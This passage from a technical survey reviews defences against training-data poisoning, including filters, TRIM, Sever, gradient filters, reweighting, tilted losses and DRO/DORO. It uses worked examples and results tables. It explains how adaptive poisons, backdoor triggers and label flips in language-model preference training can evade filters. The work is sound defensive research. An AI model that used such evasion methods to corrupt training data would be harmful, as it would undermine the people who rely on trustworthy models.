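When poisons pass the filter, filtering can slightly increase their share of the training data. For example, three poisons added to 100 clean examples make up 2.9% of the data. If the filter deletes 5% of the data and all the deleted examples are clean, the poisons' share rises to about 3.1%. The defender also loses about five clean examples for no benefit.

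### Why stronger regularisation can backfire

Regularisation is a penalty on large weights, usually (λ/2)‖θ‖², where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. Koh and colleagues found that increasing it can make the classifier more vulnerable to poisoning, even though it limits how far any one training example can move the model. This happens because the model becomes less able to fit the small group of poisons.

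Fitting the poisons can help the defender, because a model can sometimes fit a few strange examples separately, without changing its predictions on other data. Suppose a group of poisoned emails contains 25 common words and one word that never occurs in clean mail, and that fitting the group means raising its score by 10. If all these weights start at zero, the model could give the rare word a weight of 10. This would leave the scores of clean mail unchanged but add 10² = 100 to ‖θ‖². Giving each common word a weight of 0.4 would raise the score by the same amount and add only 25 × 0.4² = 4. A strong penalty on ‖θ‖² therefore favours small changes to many common words, which also affect the scores of clean mail.

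A strong penalty may also stop the model from fitting the poisons. Under the hinge loss, a poison contributes no gradient once the model classifies it correctly by a sufficient margin. If the penalty keeps the weights too small to reach that margin, the poison contributes its full gradient until training ends.

The defender can't simply remove the penalty, however, because linear text classifiers with thousands of features easily overfit, and the 2017 certificate relies on limiting the size of the weights. The value of λ that gives the best accuracy on clean data may not be the safest under attack.

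### How much should the attacker know?

One objection to these results is that the attacker knows too much. Few real attackers have a complete copy of the clean training data, the test data and the defender's code. Paudice and colleagues call perfect knowledge unrealistic, though they assume the attacker knows everything except the filter.

The usual reply is that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Koh and colleagues cite the principle of security by design, which says that a system should withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Frederickson and colleagues add that relying on an adversary's ignorance has proved ineffective in computer security generally. An attacker who lacks the real training data can also collect similar data, train a substitute model and plan the attack against that model.

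An attacker could also plausibly have some of the assumed knowledge. For example, an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to approve every article from one website knows which test examples matter, because the attacker chose them. The defender does not know the attacker's goal and therefore lacks the relevant test data.

Koh and colleagues tested parts of the assumption. Attackers who wanted to raise the overall error could still build strong attacks without seeing the test data. When the attacker was wrong about the kind of model the defender would train, only the loss filter helped the defender much. This result somewhat supports the objection for the loss filter, whose scores depend on a model that the attacker must predict, but offers little support for the other four, whose scores depend only on the data.

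Filtering can still be useful despite these attacks. The filters take little compute and stopped every attack that was not designed to evade them, which may include most of the attacks a real spam filter will face. But a filter's performance against careless attackers does not predict its performance against a careful one. On Enron, the error rates differed by about 20 percentage points. Koh and colleagues warn that testing only against basic attacks can give a "false sense of security".

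Later research has found the same weakness. According to *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), one common flaw of proposed poisoning defences is that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, easily defeat them. A useful test lets the attacker choose poisons after the defender has fixed the filter and its threshold, and measures both the trained classifier's error and the filter's recall.

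### When closeness gives the poisons away

Poisons that sit close together can look normal to a filter that searches for isolated points, but a defender can also search for suspiciously tight groups. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) did this in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. Beta poisoning, an attack from 2021, makes the classes hard for a linear model to separate. Its poisons carry the label of one class but lie in a tight cluster near the average of the other.

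Gulciftci and Gursoy tried four ways of finding the cluster. The neighbour-distance defence flags an example if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small, whereas the usual neighbour filter flags unusually large distances. The neighbour-label defence flags an example if the majority label among its nearest neighbours differs from the majority among twice as many neighbours. This can happen when a small cluster of one label sits inside a larger group of the other.

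The other two defences measure how close each example lies to the average of the opposite class. One deletes examples within a chosen distance of that average. The other groups the distances automatically and deletes the closest group. Both avoid the problem from the previous section, where poisons shifted the averages that the filter relied on. These defences use only the average of the opposite class, and beta poisons do not affect it because they carry the label of their own supposed class.

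The tests used pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories. The poison rate was 20%. In the table, precision is the share of deleted examples that were poisons.

| Defence | MNIST: recall / precision | CIFAR-10: recall / precision | CIFAR-100: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
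| Neighbour labels | 100% / 55% | 98% / 62% | 95% / 39% |
| Distance to opposite average, fixed threshold | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% |
| Distance to opposite average, automatic groups | 100% / 100% | 100% / 95% | 98% / 100% |

The neighbour-label defence found nearly all the poisons but also deleted about a fifth of the clean MNIST digits. Gulciftci and Gursoy think it mistakes genuine examples near the class boundary for poisons, because the majority label there can easily change with the number of neighbours. The other defences separated the poisons almost perfectly.

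These scores are probably better than a real defender could expect. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose each defence's settings to give the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which examples are poisons. The neighbour-distance defence worked best with a threshold between 3 and 5 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Below 3 it missed many poisons, and above 5 it deleted more and more clean examples. Gulciftci and Gursoy also expect it to struggle when clean examples are densely packed, as they could be in email, where a newsletter or a receipt may reach thousands of people in almost the same form.

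The high poison rate also helps the neighbour-distance defence, which by default averages the distances to the nearest tenth of the dataset. At a poison rate of 20%, all of a poison's neighbours can be other poisons. At the 3% that Koh and colleagues used, most of them would have to be clean, so the average would depend much less on how tightly the poisons cluster. A defender could use fewer neighbours, but small groups of similar clean examples would then look more suspicious.

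Gulciftci and Gursoy did not study attackers who try to evade the new defences, leaving that to future work. Such an attacker could spread the poisons out until they are no closer together than clean examples. An ordinary neighbour filter might catch poisons that are spread too far apart, so using both kinds of filter would narrow the attacker's choices. Nobody has measured how much damage an informed attacker could still do with poisons spaced between the two filters' thresholds.

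## Dropping examples with high loss or extreme gradients

Most of the filters described so far score an example by its position among the others. A defender can instead fit the model first, then score each example by its loss or by its gradient, which shows how strongly the example pulls on the parameters. The loss filter that Koh and colleagues defeated in 2018 computed its scores only once, using a model trained on the poisoned data. Most of the methods in this section repeat the fitting and filtering in rounds, in the hope that each deletion gives a cleaner model and therefore better scores.

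### Fit, trim and refit

Trimmed-loss training minimises the total loss over only the h examples that the model fits best, so it has to choose both the parameters θ and the set S of examples to keep:

minimise Σ ℓᵢ(θ) over the examples i in S, where S may be any set of h examples

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits the version for regression, least trimmed squares, to Peter Rousseeuw's work of 1984. Its breakdown point can approach one half, like that of the median. Finding the best set is computationally hard even for linear regression, so practical methods alternate between two easier steps:

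1. Fit the model to the current set.
2. Compute the loss of every example under that model, including those left out earlier, and keep the h examples with the smallest losses.

The procedure repeats these two steps until the kept set stops changing. Neither step can increase the total loss of the kept set, and the number of possible sets is finite, so the procedure always stops, though not always at the best set.

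Suppose the model is a line through the origin, y = wx, fitted by least squares. The best slope is w = Σxy / Σx². The clean points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) give w = 30/30 = 1. If an attacker adds (5, −10), the slope becomes (30 − 50)/(30 + 25) = −0.36. The poisoned point's residual, the gap between its actual and predicted y, is 8.2. The largest residual among the clean points is 5.5, at (4, 4). Dropping the point with the largest residual therefore removes the poison, and refitting restores w = 1.

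If the attacker adds (10, −10) instead, the slope becomes (30 − 100)/(30 + 100) = −0.54. The poison's residual is 4.6, while that of the clean point (4, 4) is 6.2, so trimming deletes the clean point. Refitting gives w = −0.75, which lowers the poison's residual to 2.5 and raises that of (4, 4) to 7.0, so the procedure stops at the wrong line.

The second poison is 20 units from the true line, compared with 15 for the first, but it also has more leverage, meaning that it pulls the fit more strongly towards itself. In this model, a point's leverage is its x² divided by Σx². The fitted line closes 45% of the gap to the first poison, (5, −10), and 77% of the gap to the second, (10, −10), so the second has a smaller residual.

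The correct line still has the lower trimmed loss, at 0 compared with about 49, so a defender could start from several different sets and keep the result with the lowest trimmed loss. But of the five possible starting sets of four points, only the one without the poisoned point leads to w = 1. With hundreds of poisoned points, a random starting set will almost always contain some.

### TRIM and the warfarin data

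Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, applied this method to poisoned linear regression and called it TRIM. TRIM starts from a random subset the same size as the clean data, so the defender has to know or estimate the poison rate.

They also proved a bound on the damage. Suppose there are n clean examples and αn poisons, and TRIM finds the best possible set of n. The total loss of that set is no greater than the loss of the clean model on the n clean examples, because keeping exactly those examples was one of the options. At least (1 − α)n of the kept examples are clean. Without a penalty on the weights, their mean squared error is therefore at most

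(error of the clean model) / (1 − α)

With α = 20%, the bound is 1.25 times the clean model's error. It applies only to the best possible set, which TRIM may not find, as with (10, −10). The bound also leaves out up to αn clean examples, which the model may fit very badly.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on datasets of house prices, loan interest rates, and doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The warfarin model predicts a patient's weekly dose from data such as demographics, genetic variants and other medication. The researchers used 1,400 records from each dataset, a third of them for training, with poison rates from 4% to 20% of the training set.

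Without a defence, under one common type of regression, a poison rate of 20% changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half the patients. At a rate of 8%, the figure was about 75%. With TRIM, the mean squared error was at most 1% higher than the clean model's for both types of regression tested and all three datasets. In one case it was 6% lower, possibly because TRIM also removed some unhelpful clean records.

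Older robust methods did much worse. On the house prices, the attack multiplied the error of one regression model by 60. Huber regression, which penalises large residuals less steeply than squared loss does, more than tripled the undefended error. The "reject on negative impact" test from spam filtering increased the undefended error by 18%. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and looks for one that fits most of the data, still had 4.7 times the clean error.

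TRIM had two advantages in these tests. The attack was designed to maximise the error of an undefended regression, not to produce poisons that would survive trimming. TRIM was also given the number of poisons. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested what happens when the defender has to guess this number, on three datasets that included warfarin. The true poison rate was 4%, and the guesses ranged from 0% to 10%. The error increased both when the guess was too low, which left poisons in the training set, and when it was too high, which removed useful clean data.

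### Trimmed loss in neural networks

Neural networks can eventually fit almost any training example, including a mislabelled one, so a low loss at the end of training is weak evidence that an example is clean. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, found that in four settings networks became accurate on clean examples sooner than on corrupted ones, which makes losses more informative early in training. Their method therefore stops the first few rounds of training early, deletes the examples with the highest losses and restarts with a fresh network.

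They tested it on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of wrong labels. Random errors replaced a label with any other class, while systematic errors gave all the mislabelled images of a class the same wrong label. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Wrong labels | All examples | Trimmed loss | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| 10%, systematic | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
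| 30%, random | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| 30%, systematic | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| 40%, systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| 50%, random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |

Trimming recovered most of the lost accuracy in every row. It did slightly better when half the labels were wrong at random than when 40% were wrong systematically, which suggests that coordinated errors are harder to remove.

Repeating the trimming also improved accuracy. On a small sample of MNIST digits with 40% systematic errors, a network trained on all the data reached 66.7% accuracy. Deleting images far from their class average raised this to 70.3%. Trimming instead gave 74.3% after one round and 85.0% after several.

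In these experiments, Shen and Sanghavi set the share of examples to keep at 5 percentage points below the true clean share. Setting it further from the true share could hurt accuracy. With 70% random errors on MNIST, a setting 15 points too low gave an accuracy of 68.0%, well below the 80.9% of a network trained on all the data.

Trimming also stopped a simple backdoor. The poisons were 250 CIFAR-10 images with a small watermark and the wrong label, about 0.5% of the training set. Across four attacks, trimming cut the attack success rate from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. It deleted 2% of the training set, about 1,000 images, so at least three-quarters of those were clean. Trimming performed poorly without early stopping. The attacker didn't try to make the watermarked images easy to learn.

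Shen and Sanghavi's guarantee covers linear and some related models when only the outputs y are corrupted. If enough of the data are clean and the inputs are well spread out, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error due to noise. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can also choose the inputs, as with (10, −10).

### Sever looks for a shared direction

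Filtering by gradient catches the poisoned point that filtering by residual missed. For y = wx with the loss ½(wx − y)², an example's gradient is x(wx − y), the prediction error multiplied by x. After the attacker adds (10, −10) and w falls to −0.54, the four clean points have gradients of −1.5, −6.2, −13.8 and −24.6, while the poisoned point has a gradient of +46.2. Deleting the example with the most extreme gradient therefore removes the poison, and refitting gives w = 1.

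When training reaches a minimum of the loss, the examples' gradients cancel out, so a single poison that balances several clean examples needs a large gradient. If there are many poisons, each one's gradient can have an ordinary length, but the gradients still have to point in roughly the same direction to move the model.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, used this to design a filter that can be added to many existing learning methods:

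1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute each example's gradient gᵢ at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the suspicion score ⟨gᵢ − ḡ, v⟩², its squared distance from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and repeat.

Suppose a model has 500 parameters, and the clean gradients vary independently in each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean gradient then has a length of about √500 = 22.4. Suppose also that a tenth of the examples are poisons, whose gradients vary in the same way but are shifted by 5 in one shared direction. Their typical length is √525 = 22.9, well within the normal range, so a filter based on length would miss most of them. But in the shared direction, the poisons are on average 5 standard deviations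 from the clean average. This raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 3.3, so Sever can find the direction and remove the poisons.

Sever's formal guarantee holds even if an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the training set with arbitrary examples. It assumes that, at all parameter values, the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction and their average is close to the true average. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then finds parameters where the gradient of the true average loss has a magnitude of at most a constant times σ√ε, plus a small allowance for imperfect training. The σ√ε term also appears in the bound for the trimmed mean, and it doesn't grow with the number of parameters. Simpler outlier filters can only tolerate a poison rate of about 1/√d for d parameters, up to a constant, or roughly 1% for 10,000 parameters.

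The guarantee is much weaker for a neural network than for a model with a convex loss, because a point where the gradient is near zero could also be a poor local minimum.

Real gradients may also violate the variance assumption. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that data often vary widely in a few directions and only slightly in many others. If clean gradients vary widely in one direction, σ is large and the bound is loose. A rare but legitimate group could also create such a direction, and Sever might then delete its members.

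### How Sever performed

Diakonikolas and colleagues first tested Sever on regression. One dataset used 410 features to predict the activity of potential drugs, with 3,084 training examples. They designed poisons to push the model towards always predicting the same value while being hard for other filters to detect. When the poisons equalled 10% of the clean data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods. Without poison, the error was 1.23. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they mainly deleted clean examples.

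The Enron spam dataset was a harder test, because Koh and colleagues' attacks had evaded five filters on this dataset. Diakonikolas and colleagues used the same family of attacks with 96 settings. The error without poison was 3%. When the number of poisoned examples equalled 1% of the number of clean ones, Sever's worst error was 7.3%, while the worst errors of the other methods ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

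At a poison rate of 3%, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. The first model had fitted some of the poisons so well that their gradients were zero, so Sever couldn't detect them. After Sever deleted other poisons and retrained, the new model misclassified the remaining ones, which then got high scores. Two rounds of deletion were too few for six of the attacks, but a third round kept the error at or below 7.4% on all six.

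These are strong results against an attack that had beaten the earlier filters, but Koh and colleagues had not designed it to beat Sever. Choosing the worst of 96 ready-made versions is a weaker test than letting an informed attacker optimise the poisons against Sever's score. The regression experiments were a somewhat stronger test because they tuned two settings of the attack against Sever, and Sever's error remained fairly low.

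The defender also knew the poison rate and used it to decide how much to delete. In the regression tests, Sever ran four rounds, each removing half as many examples as there were poisons. In total it deleted about twice as many examples as the attacker had added, so at least half of the deleted examples were clean.

### Gradient filters for neural networks

It is less clear how well gradients identify poisons in neural networks. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared the gradients of poisons and clean images while training on pictures of clothing. The poisons' gradients were generally larger and pointed in different directions, but the researchers expected the difference in direction to be less stable in the targeted attacks they reviewed. *De-Pois* (2021), which proposes a competing defence,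 warns that Sever may fail against some targeted attacks on deep networks.

Hong and colleagues limited every gradient to a fixed maximum length and added random noise. They kept all the training examples because an attack can work even when its poisons closely resemble clean examples. Their method halved the loss of accuracy from randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poison. It did little against the attack that Steinhardt and colleagues had developed for their certificate, because limiting the length of each gradient doesn't stop many poisons from pushing the model in the same direction.

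*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) removes outlying gradients each time it averages them during training. Diakonikolas and colleagues had considered filtering at every step in Sever, but found that few of the steps removed anything and that each filtering step took more computation than an ordinary training step. Sever therefore filters only after training has settled.

Gradient filters can also remove far too many examples. EPIC, an earlier defence for image networks, drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. *SAGE* (2026) compared it with a new method on CIFAR-10, where 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisons. Against one strong targeted attack, EPIC removed more than 19,000 images, over a third of the training set. The new method removed fewer than 900, but it needs a few examples already verified as clean or poisoned.

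Another approach deletes examples according to the harm they could do, without deciding whether they are poisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) applies this to language models trained on pairs of answers, where a label marks the better answer and an attacker may swap some labels. The defender removes the K pairs whose labels, if swapped, would change the gradient most. In the regression example, a similar rule would delete the point at x = 10 because of its leverage, whether its y was −10 or 10. Deleting examples this way limits the worst-case harm, but if there is no attack, the defender loses K genuine pairs and may bias the model.

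### Wrong labels are easier than attacks

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, used gradients to find training examples that make a model worse. An influence function, a standard way to estimate an example's effect, multiplies the example's gradient by two other quantities. One is the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Both are the same for every training example, so Chhabra and colleagues ignored them and looked only for unusual gradients. Their main detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the points that end up alone after few splits.

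They first tested it on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, with 250 training points, 20 of them mislabelled. Deleting the flagged points and retraining a small neural network raised its accuracy on 100 test points from 90% to 96%. Two simpler filters, based on the length of the gradient, were slightly better at telling wrong labels from right ones (98% accuracy compared with 96%), but the network retrained after using them scored only 87%. A few deleted or missed points near the boundary can affect the network's accuracy more than the overall detection rate does.

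The gains were smaller on photographs that people had sometimes mislabelled. The best gradient filter raised accuracy from 82.3% to 84.2% on a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, and from 57.4% to 61.4% on a version of CIFAR-100. The best filter varied by dataset. Each filter deleted 5% of the training set, so when 40% of the labels were wrong, it could remove at most an eighth of the mislabelled examples. Chhabra and colleagues say that choosing how much to delete is an unsolved problem for outlier detection in general.

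None of these tests involved an attacker, and random label errors are easier to handle than deliberate attacks. They happen independently, so their effects on the model partly cancel, and each wrong label usually has many correctly labelled examples nearby that counteract it. The inputs are also unchanged, so an error can't create a point with unusually high leverage. None of this is guaranteed when an attacker chooses the inputs and labels. Human labelling mistakes are intermediate in difficulty, because people tend to confuse the same pairs of classes.

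### Hard examples and inputs altered after training

Researchers have also asked whether deleting hard training examples protects a model from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly after training so that the model misclassifies them. The training data are clean in this setting, so the filter can only remove genuine examples.

Liu, Chen and Chen (2018), in *Less is More*, deleted images that a first model classified with low confidence, then trained a new model on the rest. On MNIST, the strictest version kept 24,678 of 60,000 digits. The new model classified over 92% of the altered digits correctly under a mild version of one attack, and deleting more images generally made the model harder to fool. But accuracy on ordinary images fell, for example from 94.3% to 89.4% on a dataset of house numbers as the training set shrank from 40,556 to 28,420 images. Liu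 and colleagues also built a detector that compares the outputs of the two models, but left the case of attackers who know about the detector to future work.

The benefit of dropping hard examples may depend on having little data. *PUMA* (Maroto and Frossard, 2024) used CIFAR-10 plus a million synthetic images for adversarial training, which alters the training images to make the model more robust. Dropping hard examples helped early in training, but by the end it had lowered accuracy without improving robustness.

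| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87.9% | 58.6% |
| Without the hardest 12% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| Without the easiest 22% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| PUMA | 91.4% | 58.5% |

PUMA deletes the easiest examples, which lie far from the boundary between classes, and makes smaller alterations to examples near it. A large alteration can push a nearby image across the true boundary, making its label wrong. Most of the improvement came from the smaller alterations. In one comparison, they gave 89.9% accuracy without any deletion, and also deleting the easiest fifth of the examples raised it to 90.7%. On a harder dataset of larger images, PUMA with 10% of the examples deleted raised ordinary accuracy from 38.3% to 44.7% but lowered accuracy on altered images from 14.6% to 7.2%.

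## Lowering the weight of suspicious examples

Trimmed loss, Sever and most other filters either keep an example or delete it. Reweighting lets a defender reduce the influence of an example they only partly suspect. In the ten-value example, giving the value 100 a weight of 0.1 brought the mean to about 11, close to the 10 that deletion gives. Because the value still counts, the defender loses a little less than with deletion if it was a true reading.

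But a fixed weight doesn't limit the damage. If the attacker replaces the 100 with 1,000, the mean rises to 20.9. To limit the damage, the weight has to shrink at least as fast as the value's distance from the median grows. For example, if any value more than 5 from the median gets a weight of 5 divided by its distance, the mean is about 10.6 whether the stray value is 100 or 1,000.

Lowering an example's weight has the most effect when other examples conflict with it. Suppose only one email in a training set contains a certain word. Without a penalty on large parameters, a classifier can fit that email by adjusting the word's parameter, even if the email has a weight of 0.1, because no other email affects that parameter. The classifier can therefore still learn from rare legitimate examples with low weights, but it can also learn a backdoor, since often only the poisoned examples contain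 the trigger.

### Weights learned from trusted examples

A defender who has a few trusted examples can raise the weight of training examples that help the model fit them. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, do this at every training step:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example in a small batch of training data, and the average gradient g* of the trusted examples.
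2. Give each training example the provisional weight uᵢ = max(0, ⟨gᵢ, g*⟩).
3. Divide the provisional weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model with the weighted gradients: θ ← θ − α Σ wᵢgᵢ, where α is the step size.

The rule works because a small step −αgᵢ lowers the trusted loss by about α⟨gᵢ, g*⟩. Training on an example whose gradient points against the trusted gradient would raise that loss, so the rule gives that example zero weight.

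This rule handles (10, −10), the high-leverage poison that defeated trimming in the previous section. In that example, the clean points had gradients of −1.5, −6.2, −13.8 and −24.6, and the poison had +46.2. If the only trusted example is (1, 1), whose gradient is −1.5, the poison gets a weight of zero because its gradient has the opposite sign, and the clean points get weights of 0.03, 0.13, 0.30 and 0.53.

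Ren and colleagues ran two tests of the rule on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, using a different network in each. The first test used random errors and 1,000 trusted images. The second gave every mislabelled image the same class and used 100 trusted images.

| Training method | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, errors all to one class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Trusted images only | 46.6% | 15.9% |
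| Ordinary training, then more training on trusted images | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 69.5% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 86.7% |

With random errors, weights drawn at random did almost as well as learned ones. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights act as a strong regulariser, so this test is weak evidence that the method identifies bad examples. The test with systematic errors is better evidence, since learned weights beat random ones by 17 points. However, a simpler method, stopping ordinary training early and then continuing on the trusted images, came close to the learned weights with 85.2%.

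The method also helped with rare classes. In a test on 5,000 images of fours and nines, with 200 nines for every four, error rose by only about 2 percentage points when the method used ten trusted images, five from each class. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

### One parameter that mutes or amplifies

Without trusted data, a defender can base the weights on each example's loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss with

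(1/t) · log[(1/n) Σ exp(t ℓᵢ(θ))]

Its gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights

wᵢ = exp(t ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t ℓⱼ)

The parameter t is called the tilt. The weights become more equal as t approaches 0. An example whose loss is 1 higher than another's gets about a seventh of the other's weight when t = −2, and about seven times the other's weight when t = +2. A large positive tilt makes the model minimise its largest loss, which in the ten-value example moves the fit to 55, halfway between 10 and 100.

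A negative tilt can greatly reduce the influence of even very distant values, because the weight falls exponentially as the loss grows. But the result can depend on where training starts. With the squared loss and t = −0.01, training that starts at 19 moves to 10, while training that starts at 100 stays there, because the stray value then has no loss and the nine ordinary values have losses so large that they get almost no weight.

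Li and colleagues tested a tilt of −2 on the drug-activity data that Diakonikolas and colleagues had used for Sever, after replacing some target values with random numbers. At 40% noise, the error was 1.10, compared with 2.83 for ordinary regression and 1.07 for regression on the clean examples alone. At 80% noise, the three errors were 1.68, 4.74 and 1.04. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. With 40% random label errors, tilting raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.8%, while training on only the clean images gave 82.0%. Random weights lowered accuracy to 69.9%, so their success in Ren and colleagues' experiment may have depended on the network or training setup.

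The same formula can assign weights to whole sources. Li and colleagues simulated 100 people labelling CIFAR-10, 80 of whom chose labels at random. Weighting each person by the overall loss on their labels gave 82.5% accuracy, as good as removing the 80 random labellers.

Li and colleagues say that their noise was random, not adversarial. When they made the noise structured and very large, the tilted model could fit it instead of the clean data.

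### Lowering weights gradually in a mean

A tilt needs only the losses. When the task is to estimate a mean in many dimensions, a defender can instead use the direction in which the data vary most, as Sever does with gradients, but lower weights gradually:

1. Start with all weights at 1, and compute the weighted mean μ.
2. Find the direction v in which the weighted data vary most. Stop if the variance there is no larger than clean data would plausibly have.
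3. Score each example by sᵢ = ⟨xᵢ − μ, v⟩².
4. Multiply each weight by 1 − sᵢ/s_max, where s_max is the largest score among examples that still have weight, and repeat.

Each round reduces the total weight of any set of examples by Σ wᵢsᵢ / s_max, summed over that set, which is proportional to the set's share of the variance along v. If poisons cause three-quarters of that variance, they lose three times as much weight as the clean examples. Deleting every example above a threshold does not guarantee this. Each round reduces at least one weight to zero, so the procedure always ends.

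Suppose the data are eight values of 10, a rare but genuine 20, and a poisoned value of 100. The mean is 20 and the variance is 720. The 100 is just under three standard deviations from the mean, so the rule of thumb from the first section would keep it. After one round, gradual reweighting gives the 100 a weight of zero, lowers the weights of the 10s to 0.98, and leaves the 20 at full weight. The mean becomes 11.1, the same as for the nine clean values, and the variance drops to 10.

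The defender still needs an estimate of how much the clean data vary. If the estimate is too low, the procedure continues after the poisons are gone and lowers the weight of genuine extreme values such as the 20.

### Small groups and poisons both have high losses

A model often fits a small group badly because the group contributes little to the average loss. Methods that protect small groups therefore raise the weight of examples with high losses, while methods that resist poisoning often lower it. Ren and colleagues call these "two contradicting ideas" and argue that deciding which is right for a given dataset requires a trusted set. In the tilted loss, the sign of t determines whether high-loss examples gain or lose weight.

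Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the main protective method. It trains the model for the worst case among many possible reweightings of the data. One common version minimises the average loss over the share α of examples with the highest losses. Any group that makes up at least α of the data can't have a higher average loss than that average, so the method protects the group without group labels.

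The same property amplifies poisons. If poisons make up 1% of the training set and all fall within the worst 10%, then with α = 0.1 they make up 10% of the examples that count.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed that even ordinary outliers can destabilise DRO. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy jumped up and down. After they removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples, DRO became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, which barely affected ordinary training but made DRO much worse again.

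Their remedy, DORO, drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses from each batch and applies DRO to the rest. In the ten-value example, DRO with α = 0.1 would fit 55, as a large positive tilt does, but dropping the largest loss first can bring the fit back to 10. DORO can drop an example from one batch and use it again later, once the model has changed. The table gives accuracy on the worst-off group for COMPAS, CelebA (photographs labelled by whether the person has blond hair) and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not).

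| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO did best on all three datasets, though only slightly on COMPAS. Adding the outlier step to another version of DRO improved the worst-group result on CelebA only from 67.8% to 68.3%. DRO, which is meant to protect the worst-off group, also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.0% to 82.8%.

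DORO reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. On CelebA, the best value of ε was 0.005 (0.5%), while the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. If that group had the highest losses, DORO could drop more than half of it. Zhai and colleagues found that raising ε first improved the worst group's accuracy and then reduced it.

Their theory has the same limit. If a share ε of the data are outliers and the mean squared loss on clean data is at most σ², the worst group's loss is at most the larger of

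3 · (DORO loss) and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) / α

where α is the smallest group's share. With the CelebA figures, the second expression is about 27σ, so the guarantee says little about a group that small.

DORO trains without group labels, but Zhai and colleagues chose the final model using a validation set that recorded each person's group, and found no satisfactory way to choose without it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and that its filtering can fail even when the task is only to estimate a mean.

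As another compromise, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, ignore the examples with the largest losses as likely outliers and those with the smallest as likely members of the majority, and train on the rest. A small group with the highest losses would still be ignored.

A defender who knows the groups can pursue the two aims at different levels. Li and colleagues used a negative tilt within each class to lower the weight of odd examples, and a positive tilt between classes to raise the weight of a class that the model fits badly. They tested this on HIV-1 data with 20 examples of the common class for each example of the rare class. The table gives accuracy on the rare class.

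| Method | Original labels | 30% of labels reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.3% | 24.0% |
| A form of DRO | 62.2% | 5.1% |
| Learned weights (Ren and colleagues) | 80.0% | 53.2% |
| Two-level tilt | 83.6% | 77.8% |

DRO improved accuracy on the rare class when the labels were right but reduced it to nearly zero when many were wrong. The two-level tilt did well in both cases, but an attacker could exploit it by concentrating poisons in the rare class. If the common class were 20 times as large as the rare one, poisons equal to about 5% of the clean data would make up half of the rare class, and the positive tilt might then amplify their influence.

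### When the trusted set is wrong

Learned weights depend on what the trusted set contains. In the regression example, suppose the trusted set contains (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), but also accidentally includes a copy of the poison (10, −10). The trusted gradients then average +6.2 at the poisoned fit. The gradients of all four clean training points are negative, so those points get a weight of zero, while the poison gets a weight of 1. One bad example among the four trusted ones reverses the defence because the trusted gradient is a plain average, which an outlier can dominate.

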